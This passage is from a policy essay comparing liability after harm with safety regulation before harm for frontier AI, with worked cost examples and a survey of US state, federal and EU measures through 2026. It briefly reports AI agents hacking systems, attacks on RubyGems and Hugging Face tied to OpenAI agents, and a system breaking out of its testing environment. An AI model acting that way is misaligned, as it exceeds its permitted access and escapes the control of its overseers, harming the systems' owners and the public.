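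Another reason to combine liability with safety regulation arises when potential victims can affect how much risk they face. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach find that when money can't fully compensate such victims, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with a safety standard.

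### Should obeying the rule protect a developer?

In the example, the rule works only because a developer that obeys it can still lose in court. If basic testing were a complete defence, the developer could end its liability by spending $10m, so it would do only the basic testing.

There is a good argument for giving developers some protection from liability, though. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering a market or inventing things. This is a loss if society gains more from the invention than the company does. They suggest assessing companies' risk beforehand and setting standards to match. Meeting the standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. This would help the low-risk developer from earlier, which faced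 an expected cost of $50m because a court might wrongly blame it for someone else's disaster.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that if complying with a rule fully protected developers from liability, developers would stop looking for better precautions than the rule requires, which would be a serious loss while people still understand so little about AI safety. By default, American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof.

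Reducing the penalty may be a workable compromise. If basic testing halved the damages owed, the expected cost of stopping there would be $47.5m, still more than the $40m for thorough testing, so the developer would test thoroughly. A careful developer would also lose less if a court made a mistake. But a larger reduction could easily make it cheaper to stop at basic testing.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

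The main dispute about how to combine liability with other AI policies is between Weil, who wants liability to be the main tool and other policies to deal with what it misses, and van der Merwe and colleagues, who give tort law an important but "subsidiary" role. In their view, tort law should fill the gap until there is proper regulation and then support that regulation. If they could have only one of the two, they would probably choose regulation.

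Van der Merwe and colleagues see several advantages in keeping lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts while regulators are still updating their rules. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than to influence one agency. And the prospect of damages gives developers an extra reason not to break safety rules in ways that regulators are unlikely to notice.

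But they think tort law develops too slowly to guide AI on its own, partly because most claims end in settlements, which set no precedent. They also worry about a *winner's curse*, in which the companies that most underestimate the danger are the ones that go ahead. Suppose five developers consider the same untested release, which would earn $100m and do $200m of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $50m, $120m, $200m, $280m and $350m. Their average estimate is correct, but under strict liability the most optimistic developer still releases the system, and the world loses a net $100m. If testing is compulsory, that developer still expects a $35m profit and goes ahead, but the world's loss falls to $40m.

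Weil again bases his reply on how little regulators know. Some rules will clearly be worth having, but he thinks labs that expect to be liable would very likely take the required precautions anyway. Regulators will misjudge some of the other rules, so he expects regulation to hold back more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk.

Weil also thinks regulation is good at making companies follow established practices but bad at making them discover new ones. That is a serious weakness if, as he says, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He thinks no rules could ensure safety except a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Engineers do know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but he says American rules have still almost entirely stifled that industry's growth since Congress strengthened them in 1974.

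Weil's comparison works well if developers expect to pay damages, which is the assumption behind the $30m gain, but it doesn't cover the case where they don't. No rulebook guarantees safety, but that is a weak objection to a rule that halves a risk for $40m.

For developers that don't expect to pay, he himself proposes compulsory insurance, which he admits is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. Under his plan, a developer can't deploy its system unless it has insurance or enough capital to insure itself. That is close to a licence, except that an insurer or investor decides instead of an official, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. An insurer loses its own money if it is too lenient, which is a good reason to trust it with the decision. But an official can also consider harms that will never lead to a claim.

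Weil accepts that liability alone is not enough for some dangers. A lab may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government even if it would be liable for the theft, so he thinks some security rules may be justified, along with government help. Foreign developers are also a problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but he doubts it is practical. Liability also starts to fail if a government takes over AI development, as do most forms of regulation.

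Ramakrishnan has since become more worried about relying on liability. In a 2026 article, he defends negligence law as the best basis for lawsuits over AI, but argues that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that rules that apply before harm are urgently needed.

One of his reasons is that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit may take bigger risks. Suppose a developer with $3bn has caused a $10bn disaster and expects to lose in court. It could spend all its money on a rushed release with a 10% chance of bringing in $20bn and a 2% chance of causing another disaster. On average the gamble loses $1bn, even before counting the harm from a possible second disaster. But the owners would lose the $3bn to the victims anyway, and the gamble gives them a 10% chance of paying the judgment and keeping $10bn. A regulator with the power to block the release could prevent the gamble, but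 a bigger judgment would make the developer more desperate.

### Requiring developers to find out

Ramakrishnan's other main worry is that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from studying and disclosing their own risks, as the DuPont example illustrated. This matters more in AI than in most industries because everyone else relies so heavily on developers to understand the technology. It also weakens the argument that liability works well because developers know more than others, since liability gives them a reason to avoid learning about their risks.

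A regulator that doesn't know which precautions to require can still require developers to look for the danger. Suppose an independent assessment costs $5m and shows whether the risk is 2% or 0.02%, and the regulator requires the $40m testing only if the risk is 2%. If the two risk levels are equally likely, the average gain is $25m. That is much more than the gain from requiring every developer to do the testing, and it doesn't depend on what the developer believes or expects to pay.

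The assessment has to be fairly accurate. If it missed the danger half the time, the average gain would fall to $10m, slightly less than from testing everyone. Nobody knows how well current assessments can distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.02% one, which may be the strongest reason for caution about this kind of rule. It is also a reason to pay for better assessments. Ramakrishnan quotes an article in which he and Dean Ball say that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. They agree on this although Ball is much more sceptical of liability.

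Legislatures could also use liability to encourage investigation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone after failing to look for and disclose such harms, or after failing to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't hired such investigators could be personally liable. He would also penalise a developer for leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival was using, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the disaster. This last proposal is clever because no regulator has to choose the precaution. But these penalties come after harm, so they have little effect on a developer that doesn't expect harm to happen.

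### Disclosure and later lawsuits

Disclosure rules apply before harm, but they are valuable partly because they make liability work better afterwards. Suppose a developer knows its system has a 2% chance of causing the disaster but sees only a one-in-four chance of having to pay if it does. The developer values the testing at $25m, less than it costs, and skips it. A law then requires the developer to keep and publish safety records, at a cost of $1m. If the records would double its chance of having to pay, it values the testing at $50m and does it.

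If the risk is equally likely to be high or low, this rule gains $29m on average, almost as much as perfect liability. The safe developer values the testing at $500,000 and still skips it, so it loses only the $1m. A rule that applies before harm can therefore make a large difference without being expensive, and the low-cost argument is weak against one that costs $1m.

The same disclosure rule has much less effect on a developer that underestimates the danger. If the developer also thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size, disclosure raises the value it puts on the testing from about $6m to $12.5m, but it still refuses to test. Published records might lead customers or investors to pressure it, but only if they judge the danger better than the developer does.

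Records can help courts decide what reasonable care is and whether a developer took it. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to judge negligence. It also argues that better documentation could make frontier AI safer and reduce developers' costs. A developer with good records could find it easier to defend itself. But companies have a reason to promise less in the voluntary standards they write if those promises may later count against them.

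Regulators can also learn from lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped to start some car recalls. He also cites studies in which harm to a company's reputation from litigation deterred the company more than the damages awarded. If that holds for AI, a lawsuit that reveals careless testing could affect a developer even if the award is small, though the victims would still have to get far enough in the case to see the developer's records.

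A duty to publish what a developer knows could make it run fewer tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document their risks, and count doing so as evidence that they weren't negligent. Legislatures could also use strict liability for some risks, so that a record of poor care would matter less in court. Counting the records in a developer's favour would at least make it less afraid to keep them. But a developer might then fill its files with tests that it knew its model would pass, so someone outside the company would still have to decide which tests count.

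## Where have lawmakers placed the penalty, before harm or after it?

The original 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer for large penalties if its safety plan fell short, whether or not its model had done any harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for preventing catastrophes) that met standards set with the help of a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to provide "a strong framework for effective oversight".

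### Anthropic's amendment

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it didn't support the bill as written. It asked lawmakers to drop most of the pre-harm enforcement and hold companies responsible "for causing actual catastrophes". Its main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company accepted that penalties before harm might make sense in a more mature industry.

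Anthropic also thought its version "should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk". They could choose not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

That is the low-cost argument, and it has the same weakness here, because a developer that wrongly thinks it is safe won't take the precautions. Strangers, not just the developer, would bear much of the harm.

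Anthropic wanted to keep some penalties that apply before harm. Under its proposal, the state could still sue a company that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about its plan, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. But each company would decide what its plan contained.

If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker can't realistically prevent that, but a developer can train a model to refuse. So Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

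In August, the legislature adopted many of these changes. The largest fines now applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Suppose the developer in the running example had spent $1bn on computing power, the law required the $40m testing, and the state was certain to notice if the developer skipped it. Under the earlier version, the state would fine the developer up to $100m for skipping the testing, so even a developer that saw no danger would test. Under the amended version, the developer would owe the fine only if the disaster happened or was imminent. Leaving aside imminent disasters, a 2% chance of disaster makes the expected fine at most $2m, and a developer that believed the chance was only 0.02% would expect to pay at most $20,000.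 Victims could still sue, so a developer that knew the risk and expected to pay the full $10bn would test under either version, and the amendment mattered most for developers that denied the danger.

The amended bill still let the attorney general seek an injunction to enforce any part of it before harm occurred, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic also worried that the compulsory audits might bring back some pre-harm enforcement. It described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

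### The replies and the veto

Some of the bill's supporters thought it was weak even before the amendments. On 7 August, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and didn't require companies to ask a government agency for permission before training. For someone who held that view, the bill became too weak when the amendments removed most of the fines that could apply before harm occurred.

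Many opponents weren't satisfied with the amendments either. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the changes had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" in how it was constructed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto and called the requirements premature. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to the bill's author with concerns. It also reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the bill created legal uncertainty.

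Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. We can therefore infer little from the veto about whether he preferred penalties before or after harm.

### What the states did next

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it on the grounds that powerful AI would keep advancing even without agreement in Washington, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

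Like Anthropic's 2024 proposal, SB 53 lets companies largely decide what their plans contain and lets the state punish them for breaking or misrepresenting those plans. Most incident reports are due within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for instead of SB 1047's 72 hours. But SB 53 left out a developer's share of liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Techopedia's *California's SB 53* also notes that the bill avoided the heavy liabilities of SB 1047. California therefore kept the penalties that apply before harm and left liability after harm to ordinary tort law.

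Those penalties are small, at most $1m per violation. A developer that had promised the $40m testing in its plan could skip it, pay a single fine and save $39m. It could also leave the testing out of its plan and owe nothing. The law may have more effect through the information it produces, which victims can use in later lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these maximums down to $1m and $3m. Even the original maximum for a first violation would have been less than the cost of the testing.

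Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with the California and New York laws and describes it as awaiting signature in June. By September, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was listing Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

### The Illinois shield

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce liability after harm. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which WIRED describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage (quoted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the protection wouldn't cover a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety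 protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

This is almost the reverse of a rule limited to serious harm. A developer with a 2% chance of causing $900m of property damage would expect to pay $18m, so halving that chance would save it $9m. If the damage would instead be $10bn, a developer that had published its documents and hadn't been reckless would expect to pay nothing, so halving the chance would save it nothing.

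OpenAI supported SB 3444. WIRED called this a shift, because the company had mostly opposed bills that could make AI labs liable. Policy experts told the magazine that the bill was more extreme than those OpenAI had backed before. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought it was unlikely to pass. PPC Land (2026) reported that the bill was in a Senate committee with a deadline of 24 April.

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to have safety and child protection plans and to report catastrophic incidents. It would also make them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Fortune points out that OpenAI's preferred bill doesn't cover children's safety.

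Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, relies most on liability after harm. Its only penalty is compensation for victims, and it requires no tests before release.

### Europe uses both

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by defective commercial software claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It also ends member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70m or more.

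The rules on evidence could matter as much as the rules on fault. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, the court can presume them unless the developer shows otherwise. These rules should make developers think they are more likely to have to pay damages. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company would need another legal basis to sue if an AI agent broke into its computers.

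A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people with fault-based claims by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

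Europe also has large penalties that can apply before any harm occurs. Axios reports that it has begun enforcing the AI Act, its main law on AI. Under the Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $10bn in revenue, 3% is $300m. Such a fine could make the $40m testing worthwhile even for a developer that saw no danger, if the Act required the testing and the developer expected the Commission to fine it for skipping the tests.

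### Congress in 2026

The American federal government was still choosing between these approaches in late 2026. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in October his administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

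These positions are consistent under the low-cost argument, since someone who thinks disasters won't happen should expect few lawsuits. But the policy deters developers only if they expect to lose those lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Without a change in the law, the developer in the running example would do the testing only if it saw at least a 40% chance of having to pay.

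Several members of Congress want to make that chance higher:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains.
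- Lori Trahan followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act, from 2025, would create federal claims against developers for defective design or failure to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee has published a summary of it.

Hawley's claim that his bill would give companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe is too strong. But liability may well work better for hacking than for rare catastrophes, because agents have already hacked systems often enough for developers to take the risk seriously. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software registry, that independent researchers later tied to OpenAI agents. OpenAI said it was investigating. The bill could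 also deter managers who don't worry about their company's money, since Murphy says managers could go to prison.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would apply before harm as well as after it. State and federal attorneys general could go to court to block a developer that was only attempting a hacking offence.

The FRONTIER Act relies much more on rules that apply before harm. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The bill's sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the announcement from Lori Trahan's office, Representative Houchin said the public should hear about incidents like one in which a system had just broken out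 of its developer's testing environment.

WLRN reports that companies that don't comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the discussion draft that preceded the bill allowed fines of up to $1m per violation per day. If the law required the $40m testing and the state charged the full $1m for each day the developer went without it, the fines would equal the cost of the testing after 40 days. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the discussion draft from Lori Trahan's office also mentions injunctions.

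The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model, but only after finding in writing that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. A 2% chance of a disaster eight years from now probably wouldn't count as imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier by making companies fix gaps in their safety measures.

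### Anthropic's second proposal

Anthropic's position has also moved towards rules that apply before harm. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, the company expected that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for "more serious and binding regulation". The company's new framework would make developers test their models, publish summaries of the results and pay for an independent review. Fines would depend on a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

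By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on this framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

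Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill does seem weaker on the power to stop a model, because the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department act on its own finding. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

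Neither bill had become law by then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when the new members take over in January will have to start again.

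The table compares the measures whose penalties are reasonably clear.

| Measure | What triggers a penalty | Is harm required? | Maximum penalty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as amended | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | Not if the threat is imminent | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat; damages are separate | Vetoed, September 2024 |
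| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a plan, misleading the public, not reporting an incident | No | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaking its safety and reporting duties | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm caused intentionally or recklessly, or without the required documents | Yes | Damages under existing law | In committee, April 2026 |
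| Rhode Island SB 358 | Harm from conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Yes | Compensation for the harm | Proposed in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm to a person from a defective product | Yes | Full compensation, with no EU cap | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Harm caused by fault | Yes | Damages under national law | Withdrawn in 2025 |
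| FRONTIER Act | Not complying with its duties or with a suspension | No | $1m per violation per day in the June draft | In House committee, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Breaking its safety duties; an imminent catastrophic risk for a suspension | No | Revenue-based fines in the June framework; suspension | Private draft, November 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent without reasonable safeguards | Not for a suit to block an attempt | Damages and prison | Announced October 2026 |
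| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties | Yes | Damages | Draft, October 2026 |

On the same day that Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Other members of Congress want to go further than liability or audits. WLRN describes one bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, and another, which had not been introduced as of September, that would permanently ban "superintelligence".

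### What lobbying says about expected costs

Supporting a bill takes little effort, so OpenAI could support SB 3444 even if it expected little liability. Its support therefore doesn't show that it thinks its models are more likely to cause a catastrophe than it admits.

Suppose a developer's support would raise a shield's chance of passing by five percentage points, and the shield would protect it from paying for the $10bn disaster. If the developer thinks the chance of that disaster is 2%, its expected liability is $200m, so its support is worth $10m to it. If it thinks the chance is 0.02%, its support is worth $100,000. A public statement might cost less than $100,000, in which case the developer would make one whichever estimate it held. We can infer more from expensive support. If a developer spent $5m for the same five points and cared only about this liability, its expected liability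 would have to be at least $100m.

Companies rarely lobby for only one reason. A company may want to avoid undeserved lawsuits, or it may hope that one state's law will become a national model. SB 3444 could appeal to a company that mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every state, because the bill would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements and would let developers comply through an agreement with a federal agency.

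Support for liability is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic asked California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes. It may have thought its own models were safe, or that its rivals would pay more. Or, as it said, it may have judged the danger to be serious and wanted everyone, including itself, to have a stronger reason to prevent it. The requirement to have a safety plan would have added little burden, because Anthropic already had one.

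Under its own 2026 draft, Anthropic would have to pay for outside evaluations, but the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could seek to suspend its models. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that experience might accept more rules that apply before harm in return for a judge's decision before any suspension, even if it expected to pay nothing in damages.

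The fight over SB 1047 comes closer to a test, because lawmakers changed when the largest penalties applied and companies could respond. Anthropic opposed the original bill but thought the amended one would probably do more good than harm. This suggests that fines before harm were a large part of its objection. But the amendments also dropped the proposed state agency and changed other duties, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the fines. Other companies still opposed the amended bill, but they could have objected to its audits and injunctions even if they thought harm was almost impossible, so their opposition doesn't show that they expected to cause disasters.

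Contracts may be slightly better evidence than public letters, since they determine who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the company accepts lower prices or fewer customers to keep this clause, it presumably thinks the liability is worth avoiding. But customers may have few alternatives, in which case the clause costs the provider almost nothing. The clause also mostly concerns frequent, ordinary errors. A hospital that never signed the contract could still sue the developer, so the terms are weak evidence of what the company expects to pay for a catastrophe that hurts strangers.
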